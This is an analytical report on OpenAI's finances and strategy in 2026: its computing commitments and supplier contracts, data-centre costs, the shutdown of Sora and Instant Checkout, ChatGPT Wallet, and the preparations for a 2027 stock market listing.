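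The Decoder reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell to 33%, short of a 46% target, as the cost of running its models quadrupled. The adjusted figure may include some costs of serving free users that the audited accounts count as marketing, though this is a guess. Cheaper tokens also don't guarantee cheaper products. If the cost of a token halves but an AI agent uses four times as many tokens per task, each task costs twice as much.

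OpenAI has also tried to reassure investors by showing that its revenue grew with its computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence that capacity drives revenue, because a company with more customers needs more chips anyway. Tom's Hardware also noted that OpenAI's share of the consumer market had fallen from around 90% in 2024 to 60–70% in 2025, so capacity alone did not keep customers from leaving.

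The reported figures allow a rough test of whether extra spending pays off:

| Period | Revenue for each dollar of operating costs |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 cents |
| 2025 | 38 cents |
| First quarter of 2026 | 38 cents |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 35 cents |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 43 cents |

This is only an approximation, because operating costs include salaries and marketing as well as computing. It shows some progress, but not steady progress. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and operating costs by $4.5 billion, so OpenAI's loss grew even in its best quarter for growth. The argument works only if revenue starts to grow by more than costs.

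Whether OpenAI can turn a profit depends mainly on its research spending. The company expected to spend nearly $440 billion on training models by 2030, about two-thirds of its planned computing costs, according to The Decoder. Cutting research computing by about 70% in 2028 would eliminate that year's projected $85 billion cash burn if sales did not suffer. They probably would, because customers can switch to a competitor with better models, as many businesses did when Anthropic's coding tools became popular. Research on that scale is therefore a recurring cost of staying in business rather than a one-time investment.

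## The computing capacity OpenAI had promised to buy

When the round closed on March 31, 2026, OpenAI had committed to around $665 billion in future purchases, mostly of computing, which was more than five times the $122 billion it had just raised. The $665 billion figure comes from The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements, as relayed by The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

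OpenAI's balance sheet showed no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. This is normal accounting, because a company generally doesn't record a debt for a service until the supplier delivers it. Someone who signs a two-year phone contract at $50 a month has promised to pay $1,200 but does not yet owe the last payment. Investors still need to know about such promises, because OpenAI will eventually have to pay.

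### Four things that headlines call commitments

A compute commitment is a contract or announced plan to buy or rent chips, cloud services or data center capacity in future years. News reports often use the term for four quite different things:

- A binding purchase contract obliges OpenAI to pay if the supplier delivers. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, worth about $300 billion, is probably the largest, though its terms are not public.
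- A contract with exit rights can end early. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The deal could bring SpaceX as much as $45 billion by May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is therefore firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.
- An announced target in gigawatts describes what companies hope to build. The letter of intent that OpenAI and Nvidia published in September 2025, for at least 10 gigawatts, was a target of this kind.
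- A partner may also spend its own money on buildings and chips that OpenAI will rent. Adding that spending to OpenAI's rent counts the same data center twice.

Reports in August 2026 gave different capacity figures for a site in Pike County, Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, put the campus at 10 gigawatts. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) put OpenAI's agreement at up to roughly 8 gigawatts, with the first 0.8 gigawatts expected by 2028. Nvidia's guarantees cover about 4.25 gigawatts. These figures can all be correct, but OpenAI can expect to use only the 0.8 gigawatts soon.

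### What a gigawatt costs and who pays for it

A gigawatt of AI data center capacity generally costs $50 billion or more, according to Parekh. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a similar cost per gigawatt for the Ohio campus.

Most of the money goes to chips and other computing hardware, for which the investor Tunguz uses a benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt. now財經's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* puts the investment in OpenAI's planned 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia at more than $30 billion, or about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. That is too little to include the chips, so it probably covers mainly land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment.

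Who pays first depends on the deal:

- Under a cloud contract, the supplier buys the chips and arranges the building, then recovers the cost from OpenAI's fees. DIGITIMES noted that Oracle might have to borrow to buy the chips.
- In Ohio, OpenAI will rent the data center from SB Energy, according to Fortune (2026).
- In Georgia, OpenAI is developing the data center itself. The local utility, Georgia Power, will deliver the electricity in stages between 2028 and 2032, according to 秦 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出*.

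Renting data centers costs OpenAI more in the end than building them. Oracle's contract covers 4.5 gigawatts and averages $60 billion a year from 2027, so OpenAI would pay about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years, and Oracle would presumably still own the equipment. The fees also have to cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit. In return, OpenAI avoids paying $50 billion per gigawatt before it has earned anything from the data centers.

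### The suppliers OpenAI named at closing

In its closing announcement, OpenAI listed Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as its cloud companies. Its chips would come from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and from its own design project with Broadcom. For data centers, it named Oracle, SoftBank and "SBE", presumably SB Energy. OpenAI said it had moved beyond a small number of core providers over the previous 15 months, but it still used Nvidia chips for its training and most of its inference.

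PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, listed what OpenAI owed or planned to spend with seven suppliers as of late April:

| Supplier | Amount | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion | An estimate for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips |
| Oracle | $300 billion | Reported value of a cloud contract |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Announced cloud purchases |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Announced cloud purchases |
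| Nvidia | $100 billion | The same sum Nvidia once intended to invest in OpenAI |
| AMD | $90 billion | An estimate for 6 gigawatts of chips |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | A cloud contract and its later expansions |

These amounts add up to $1.25 trillion, although PitchBook gives the total as "over $1.15 trillion". It cites Tunguz, whose earlier total was $1.15 trillion, and apparently added Amazon's extra $100 billion to the list without updating the total.

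The Nvidia entry probably doesn't belong in the list, because it matches an abandoned plan for Nvidia to pay OpenAI. The Broadcom figure is Tunguz's own estimate, based on 10 gigawatts at $35 billion each. AMD's deal was unusual because OpenAI could receive up to 10% of AMD's shares as it installed the chips.

Without Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, the list contains $710 billion of cloud contracts. That is close to the $665 billion in OpenAI's accounts, and the gap narrows further because OpenAI had already paid part of some contracts. So the $665 billion probably consists mainly of cloud contracts, and most of the chip plans were probably not yet binding. The match isn't exact, because PitchBook left out OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras and its agreement with Google.

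### Why the total fell from $1.4 trillion and rose again

OpenAI's estimates of its computing costs changed several times in less than a year:

| Date | Amount | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than $150 billion | Forecast spending on computing, 2025 to 2030 | Fortune (2025) |
| Late 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Developing 30 gigawatts | CGTN (2026) |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for total spending through 2030 | CGTN |
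| March 31, 2026 | About $665 billion | Purchase commitments, over an undisclosed period | The Next Web |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Forecast spending through 2030 | Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Forecast spending on computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | Stan |

The February target was less than half the earlier figure, probably mostly because it covered a shorter period. Analysts at the bank HSBC had estimated that OpenAI would spend $792 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure by 2030, out of commitments that would reach $1.4 trillion by 2033, according to Fortune (2025). On that estimate, about $608 billion would be spent after 2030, equal to roughly three-quarters of the $800 billion difference.

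The two figures probably also included different costs. Altman's $1.4 trillion is about $47 billion for each of the 30 gigawatts, close to the full cost of building them, so it seems to include money that partners would spend first and recover from OpenAI later. The $600 billion target is only $20 billion per gigawatt, which would make sense if OpenAI rented most of the capacity and paid much of the rent after 2030.

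OpenAI did not cut its target for physical capacity. In April, two months after giving investors the lower figure, it told them it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh. It had 1.9 gigawatts in January, according to IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026).

The forecast rose to $750 billion in July because OpenAI had signed new cloud deals and wanted to build more data centers of its own, according to 东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026). An OpenAI presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion. Stan cautions that this figure covers infrastructure as well as computing, so part of the increase since February may come from a change of definition.

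Sources disagree about what the $665 billion is. The Decoder presents it as a forecast of what OpenAI would spend on training and running its models, and Parekh also treats it as an earlier version of the $750 billion forecast. OpenAI's forecast and its contracts might have come to the same amount by coincidence, or some reports may have confused the two. The Next Web's description of the figure as the total of OpenAI's contracts is more convincing, because it refers to the financial statements and the known cloud deals add up to a similar sum.

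### When OpenAI has to pay

OpenAI has not published a payment schedule, so the table below gives a rough estimate for the four largest cloud contracts with known values. It spreads each contract's value evenly over its term, which is five years from 2027 for Oracle, eight from 2026 for Amazon, and five from 2025 for CoreWeave. Microsoft's term is not public, so the table uses Tunguz's estimate of six years, with an assumed start in 2026.

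| Year | Oracle | Microsoft | Amazon | CoreWeave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | $42 billion | $17 billion | $4 billion | $63 billion |
| Each year from 2027 to 2029 | $60 billion | $42 billion | $17 billion | $4 billion | $123 billion |
| 2030 and 2031, each year | $60 billion | $42 billion | $17 billion | None | $119 billion |
| 2032 and 2033, each year | None | None | $17 billion | None | $17 billion |

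On this schedule, OpenAI's bill would nearly double in 2027, and a single year's payments would use up all $122 billion. The real increase will probably be more gradual, because suppliers can't charge for data centers they haven't finished. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that OpenAI's contracts with Oracle had grown to 6 gigawatts by September 2026, with most of that capacity still in development.

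Investment banks told IFR that more than $80 billion of deferred commitments would fall due in 2026. OpenAI replied that the banks' estimates "aren't accurate". AI Usage Global reports a projection of about $50 billion for computing that year. This fits OpenAI's later results better, because the company's total operating costs for the first nine months, including salaries and marketing, were $57.5 billion.

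PitchBook warned that Oracle alone would cost OpenAI more in 2027 than its expected net revenue, which PitchBook put at $53 billion. OpenAI later projected revenue of $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion for that year, so it expected to spend about $145 billion. The four cloud contracts would take $123 billion of that, leaving $22 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. OpenAI could probably manage that, but only if it met a revenue target three times its 2026 forecast.

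In the July presentation, OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure through 2030 and to take in $840 billion of revenue, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. This spending would exceed revenue by $16 billion over five years, so investors or lenders would in effect have to cover that gap and all the company's other costs.

Stan says OpenAI could raise its computing budget while lowering its forecast cash burn because partners were financing much of the construction. This reduces OpenAI's cash burn in the early years, but OpenAI repays its partners through rent. A higher sales forecast probably also helped. In February, OpenAI expected revenue of just over $280 billion in 2030, according to Fortune (2026), and by July it expected $350 billion.

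### OpenAI's own chip

In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip designed for inference. Broadcom planned to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of the chips in its 2027 fiscal year, according to 鲍 and 张, about an eighth of the 10 gigawatts the companies had announced. Broadcom warned that the timing would depend on land, electricity and finished data center buildings.

A company that designs its own chip can leave out features it doesn't need and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Amazon claims its Trainium chips cut costs by 30% to 40% on some tasks compared with Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware. But OpenAI started much later than its competitors, and the software that makes such chips useful takes years to mature. Google began work on its own AI chips in 2013, and Amazon released its first in 2018.

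Jalapeño could give OpenAI more bargaining power with Nvidia even if it handles only part of OpenAI's computing. But it does little to reduce OpenAI's existing obligations, because the company must still pay Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon under their contracts.

### Stargate and the projects that changed

Stargate began in January 2025 as a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. OpenAI has since used the name for projects in other countries. The $500 billion was a target for everyone involved, including lenders, and OpenAI was never required to pay it alone.

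The first large site, in Abilene, Texas, was operating at scale by July 2026, and OpenAI was using it to train its most advanced models, according to 秦. But 东方财富网 reported that poor progress on the wider Stargate program was one reason OpenAI decided to build more data centers itself.

Tom's Hardware reported early in 2026 that OpenAI couldn't finance its own data centers and was trying to control the design of the hardware instead. It had hired Sachin Katti, formerly Intel's chief technology and AI officer, to lead its infrastructure organization, so that future deals would follow OpenAI's hardware requirements. On July 22, OpenAI announced the Georgia site, called Project Camellia. The first few hundred megawatts should start operating in 2028, so the project won't relieve a shortage before then.

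OpenAI and its partners dropped or delayed other plans in 2026. OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a British project it had announced with Nvidia and the cloud company Nscale in September 2025. It also replaced the 10-gigawatt plan in Nvidia's letter of intent with an agreement for 5 gigawatts.

OpenAI committed to buy more under its large cloud contracts in the same year that it scaled back some of its most publicized plans. Amazon's contract grew by $100 billion in February, and the capacity in Oracle's grew by a third, from 4.5 to 6 gigawatts.

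### Is the capacity an advantage or a burden?

OpenAI calls computing capacity "a strategic advantage". It argues that more capacity leads to better models and products, which bring in more revenue to spend on further capacity. If chips and electricity are scarce, a company that reserves them early also keeps them from its competitors.

Computing capacity seemed scarce for much of 2026. 鲍 and 张 report that in September a person familiar with the figures told The New York Times that OpenAI still felt very short of computing power. They also report an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the supply chain could meet only about 70% of demand, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

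Anthropic's experience is better evidence that ordering early was not foolish. Late in 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months, for at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to The Information's count as relayed by Parekh. Anthropic had planned more cautiously than OpenAI and then needed far more capacity than it expected.

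PitchBook argues the opposite, that the contracts "do not flex downward" while revenue can fall. For example, a hypothetical company with $100 of revenue, $80 of computing costs and $20 of other costs breaks even. A one-fifth fall in revenue would cause a loss of $20 if computing costs were fixed, but only $4 if the company could cut them by a fifth too.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI can reduce what it has ordered. Finance chief Sarah Friar wrote in January that OpenAI structured its contracts "with flexibility" and committed money in stages as demand appeared. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*, she also reportedly told colleagues that the commitments could strain the company's finances if revenue growth did not speed up. Both statements may be true, since a contract can let a customer switch chip types without letting it spend less.

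PitchBook overstates how rigid the obligations are, because its list includes Nvidia's abandoned plan and estimates for chips that OpenAI may never buy. The cloud contracts are a more serious constraint. IFR thought they would be hard to renegotiate because investors were already criticizing some suppliers for relying so heavily on OpenAI. But those suppliers would lose a great deal if OpenAI defaulted. Oracle had $638 billion of signed orders in 2026, according to 鲍 and 张, and OpenAI's $300 billion contract would account for nearly half of that. Oracle might well accept later payments to keep a customer that large.

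If OpenAI defaulted, others could bear part of the cost. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI that taxpayers deserved answers to ensure they would not end up "on the hook for OpenAI's bills". HSBC's analysts, who did not assume a rescue, estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030 from investors, lenders or higher revenue.

By December 2026, the case for caution had become stronger. OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown for two months, and The Information reported that OpenAI's spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. It also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If capacity became plentiful, competitors could rent it for less than OpenAI had agreed to pay, unless OpenAI's contracts let its prices fall too.

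## The products OpenAI dropped in early 2026

In the last full week of March 2026, days before the funding round closed, OpenAI announced that it would end Sora, its video generator, pulled back from selling goods inside ChatGPT, and shelved a planned erotic version of the chatbot. Executives had just told staff that the company was doing too many things at once.

### The internal case for focus

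When chips are scarce, the cost of a product includes the income the company could have earned by using them for something else, which economists call opportunity cost. Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips for $3 million a month and uses them to run a video app that brings in $4 million. If a coding tool could bring in $7 million from the same chips, keeping the app costs the company $3 million a month in lost income, even though the app more than covers the rent. If the company has spare chips, it can run both products, and closing the app would only lose revenue.

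Engineers and managers are scarce too, so a product that needs few chips can still be expensive.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, made a similar argument at a company-wide meeting in March. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. She told staff to "nail productivity", especially for business customers, and called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were choosing which work to scale back. The Decoder, summarizing the same report, wrote that OpenAI now believed it had made itself vulnerable by launching as many products as possible at once.

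Arámburo (2026) reports in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* that OpenAI declined to comment. However, Peers notes in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* that The Information had also reported Simo's message, so the account does not depend on one newspaper.

### Sora

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, and a Sora app for making and sharing short videos. OpenAI hoped the app would grow into a new kind of social network. The app was invitation-only at first but still had 100,000 downloads on its first day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

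Downloads of OpenAI's Sora video app had fallen 45% by January, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and the app had dropped out of the top 100 on Apple's US App Store.

OpenAI announced on March 24 that it would close Sora. It shut the app and website on April 26 and set September 24 as the closing date for the API. Users could export their videos and spend leftover credits on Codex, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that the company also reversed its plans to put video generation inside ChatGPT.

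An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was closing Sora as "we focus and compute demand grows", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The Sora researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world, now to help develop robots. The closure therefore freed chips for other products, but OpenAI did not say it would move the researchers to coding.

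OpenAI was losing about $1 million a day on Sora, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Particle's *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round to Build a Unified AI Superapp*. That comes to $365 million a year, or about 1.5% of the cash OpenAI then expected to burn in 2026. Sora probably used a similarly small share of OpenAI's total computing. OpenAI may have been more worried about the future cost, since video inside ChatGPT would have been available to far more people than the Sora app.

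The closure also ended a three-month-old agreement with Disney. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters, including Mickey Mouse, for use in Sora videos for three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal was entirely in warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney's staff were still working on Sora projects the evening before the announcement and felt "blindsided", according to eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown*. The investment, equal to about 0.8% of the $122 billion round, had never closed, so OpenAI had no money to return.

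### Shopping inside ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout the day before the Sora app. As OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) explained, a purchase worked as follows:

1. A user asked for something like running shoes under $100, and ChatGPT showed suitable products from across the web.
2. If the seller had enabled Instant Checkout, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, address and payment without leaving the chat.
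3. ChatGPT sent the details to the seller's system through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared technical standard that OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe.
4. The seller accepted or declined the order, took the payment, shipped the goods and handled any returns.

Sellers paid OpenAI a small fee for each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed, although support for Instant Checkout was one factor in how it ranked sellers of the same item. The service began with single-item orders from American sellers on Etsy. OpenAI said more than a million merchants using Shopify's online store software would join "soon".

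Shopify's president said on March 3, 2026, that only around a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* counts all of them as ChatGPT sellers, but the number for ChatGPT may have been lower because his figure covered all the AI tools.

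A person familiar with the project told The Information that shoppers researched products in the chatbot but did not buy them there. EcomCrew writes that OpenAI never built a system to collect state sales taxes, and takes this as a sign that sales stayed small. But the missing tax system could equally have kept sales small by keeping merchants from joining.

By early March, OpenAI was telling reporters that checkout would move to apps, the small programs that companies such as Instacart and Target run inside ChatGPT. On March 4, Walmart's Daniel Danker called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time", according to Retail Insight Network. OpenAI confirmed the change on March 24, the day it announced Sora's closure. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the first version of Instant Checkout had not offered enough flexibility, so merchants could use their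 own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products.

OpenAI kept and expanded the rest of its shopping service. It added side-by-side product comparisons and extended the protocol so that retailers could send OpenAI their catalogs, which Target, Sephora, Best Buy and others were already doing. Shopify's merchants still appeared in ChatGPT, but shoppers paid in the merchant's own store, which opened in a browser inside the app. Walmart introduced a ChatGPT app with its own payment system and loyalty program. OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*.

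More than 300 of the apps that were supposed to take over were available by the end of March, but users had trouble finding them and the partner companies limited what the apps could do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026).

OpenAI closed the round a week after it pulled back from the part of shopping that earned it a fee on each sale. Its announcement of the round still named commerce, along with health and scientific discovery, among the areas it had "expanded into". That was true of product search, but the announcement did not mention the pullback.

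### The adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it after objections from staff, advisers and investors. The company said on March 26 that the plan was on hold indefinitely, amid concerns about risks to society and its reputation (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). The feature would also have needed a reliable way to keep children out.

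### Coding, business customers and the superapp

OpenAI wanted to put the computing capacity it freed into coding tools, business customers and a "superapp", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. Codex needed more chips because its usage was growing by more than 70% a month in March, according to OpenAI, a rate that would multiply it almost fivefold in three months. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, met hundreds of customers in her first 90 days and described an "immense sense of urgency" among them in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026). Her job is to sell to those customers, so this is weaker evidence of demand than the usage figures.

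The superapp would combine ChatGPT, Codex, web browsing and OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) in one program. The plan had leaked through an internal memo in March, and OpenAI confirmed it when it announced the round, according to The Keyword. OpenAI argued that people "do not want disconnected tools". It also expected people who used ChatGPT at home to bring it to work, so its huge free audience would help it win business customers. A single program would also be cheaper to improve than several.

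In June, OpenAI was preparing to rebuild ChatGPT along these lines, with agents, coding and apps from companies such as Booking.com and Canva, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). At its developer conference on September 29, it opened ChatGPT to outside developers as a shared workspace for people and agents. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) listed more than 20 major announcements, so the company was still releasing a lot, but it had built most of its new features around ChatGPT.

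OpenAI also made exceptions to its new focus. On April 2, two days after the round closed, Simo announced that the company had bought the talk show TBPN. Her leave for health reasons became public the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Her absence left the new focus without its main advocate just as it began.

### What had returned by December 2026

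OpenAI brought back buying through ChatGPT on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) had described OpenAI as steering its business tools toward product discovery.

With the wallet, an AI agent does the shopping. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number that the agent can use without access to the real one, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

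| | Instant Checkout, 2025 | ChatGPT Wallet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it at launch | US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | US adults on the Pro plan |
| What the seller had to do | Connect its systems to OpenAI's protocol | Let agents use its website and recognize their payments as legitimate |
| How the user paid | Inside the chat | Through an agent, with a card token |

With the new design, OpenAI no longer has to sign up sellers one by one, which was the main weakness of the old one. But some retailers ban AI agents from their sites (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI's product lead for payments, Chaya Nayak, called the wallet "the next step" after product discovery, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). That description makes the March retreat sound more like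 a planned pause than it probably was.

Another company may revive Sora, which did not return as an OpenAI product. In October, OpenAI was negotiating to let a start-up adapt Sora for filmmakers in exchange for shares, according to a report by The Information cited in 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora at OpenAI. The two companies had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which developers usually guard closely. The deal could let OpenAI profit from a model it no longer used without assigning its own staff to it.

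The adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Did pressure for profit cause the cuts?

OpenAI's move from free videos to paid coding tools fits a desire for more revenue from each chip much better than the pressure to become profitable that many reports cited. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to reduce its losses, it would have cut its largest expenses. Sora was too small to make that difference, and the company's operating loss kept growing through the third quarter. Neither motive explains why OpenAI dropped the adult mode, which might well have attracted subscribers and which investors helped to stop.

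Weak use is the best explanation for the end of Instant Checkout. The retreat was already under way when Simo's remarks became public, and the replacement product works quite differently. Weak use also contributed to Sora's closure, but it does not show that people had lost interest in AI video. Google and Elon Musk's xAI kept working on it, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, and by October the field was "enjoying a quiet renaissance", according to The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*. Sora had failed to hold an audience as a social network. It might have done better as a tool for professional filmmakers, the market Utopai is betting on.

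Competition from Anthropic, especially together with the shortage of chips, is the strongest explanation for closing Sora because it fits both when OpenAI acted and where the resources went. Simo named Anthropic as the reason for urgency, OpenAI moved computing to the products in which Anthropic was ahead, and business customers provided more than half of its revenue by November. The shortage alone is less convincing because OpenAI had enough capacity to cut prices and serve many new customers that summer, yet it did not reopen Sora.

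Sora had also caused legal and safety worries. It "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere", according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), partly because people could use it to make deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people). These worries probably didn't drive the decision to close it, since OpenAI planned to keep the API open for five months after the app closed and later discussed giving another company deep access to the model. The Disney agreement had also offered a legal way to use famous characters. Concern about harm and reputation explains the decision to drop the adult mode far better than it explains the closure of Sora.

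The last possible explanation is that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing. investingLive (2026) argued that public investors would want a clearer route to lasting revenue, and that business customers are more predictable than consumers trying out new tools. In June, according to *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026), the Financial Times also linked the superapp to the planned listing. But a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have made much the same changes. The wallet and the Sora talks came after Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing, when OpenAI had less need to look focused. However, agents had also become good enough by then to do the shopping, so the timing proves little.

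## The plan to list on the stock market

In June 2026, ten weeks after the round closed, OpenAI submitted draft paperwork for a stock market listing. It could have listed as early as September, but by December it expected to list in the first half of 2027. Until it lists, the round's investors have no easy way to sell their shares, and outsiders must rely on leaks for most of what they know about the company's finances.

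### How an IPO works

In the United States, a company usually goes through these steps to hold an initial public offering (IPO):

1. The company has its accounts audited. A company as large as OpenAI needs three years of audited results, so a listing in spring 2027 would normally show 2024, 2025 and 2026.
2. It hires investment banks and drafts a Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks. It can submit the draft to the SEC confidentially.
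3. SEC staff send comments, and the company revises the draft. They check whether the document tells investors enough, not whether the shares are worth buying.
4. The company publishes the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts to market the shares, a condition set out in the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*.
5. Executives present the company to large investors in a series of meetings called a road show. The banks record how many shares each investor would buy and at what price.
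6. The company and its banks use those orders to set the price, and trading usually starts the next day.
7. Employees and large shareholders usually agree not to sell for 180 days, a restriction called a lockup, so that their shares don't flood the market.

Confidential review lets a company delay or withdraw its IPO without public scrutiny, according to Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*. OpenAI gave up much of that benefit when it announced its filing. The SEC publishes its comments and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, so people who buy in the IPO can't read them before buying.

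### What OpenAI would gain and give up

Finance chief Sarah Friar said in April 2026 that it was good to be able to raise money in public markets because "they're much bigger than the private markets", according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). But an IPO would not necessarily raise more than a private round. All US IPOs in 2025 together raised roughly $45 billion, according to PitchBook, and SpaceX raised just over $85 billion in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's March round was larger than either. The greater advantage of being listed is that a company can later sell more shares within days instead of negotiating with each investor for months.

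Listed shares are also more useful as payment, because employees and the owners of companies that OpenAI wants to buy could sell them at a known price once any lockup ended. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* adds that business customers may trust a supplier more if they can read its accounts regularly. Friar called a listing a "credentializing moment" for similar reasons.

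In return, OpenAI would have to publish results every quarter, and bad results could lower its share price the same day. The SEC (2026) proposed in May to let listed companies report twice a year instead, which could lighten that burden. Groups including the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, objected that less frequent reports would leave investors less informed, according to *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026).

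In December 2025, Altman said he was "0%" excited to run a public company and that it might be "really annoying" for OpenAI to be one, according to Fortune (2025).

### What people expected when the round closed

In autumn 2025, Altman called an IPO OpenAI's "most likely path". That October, Reuters reported that the company might file in the second half of 2026 and raise at least $60 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Mulling $1 Trillion IPO as AI Costs Compound*. A spokesperson replied that an IPO was not OpenAI's focus and that the company could not possibly have set a date. By January, OpenAI was holding informal talks with banks and had hired finance executives to prepare for a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

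The round also hinted at a listing. A listing would have obliged Amazon to pay the rest of its $50 billion, and OpenAI let individuals invest through banks and ARK's funds. In April, Friar said OpenAI might reserve part of the IPO for individual investors, according to Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026).

Amazon's contract is weak evidence of when OpenAI planned to list, because it ran until the end of 2028 and the clause would have made sense even without a planned date. The bank talks and the hiring are better evidence, since a company with no plans to list soon would have had little reason for either.

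Soon after the round, PitchBook considered a listing in mid- to late 2027 more realistic than one in 2026, because investors would want several more quarters of results to tell whether OpenAI could afford its computing contracts.

### From a September debut to 2027

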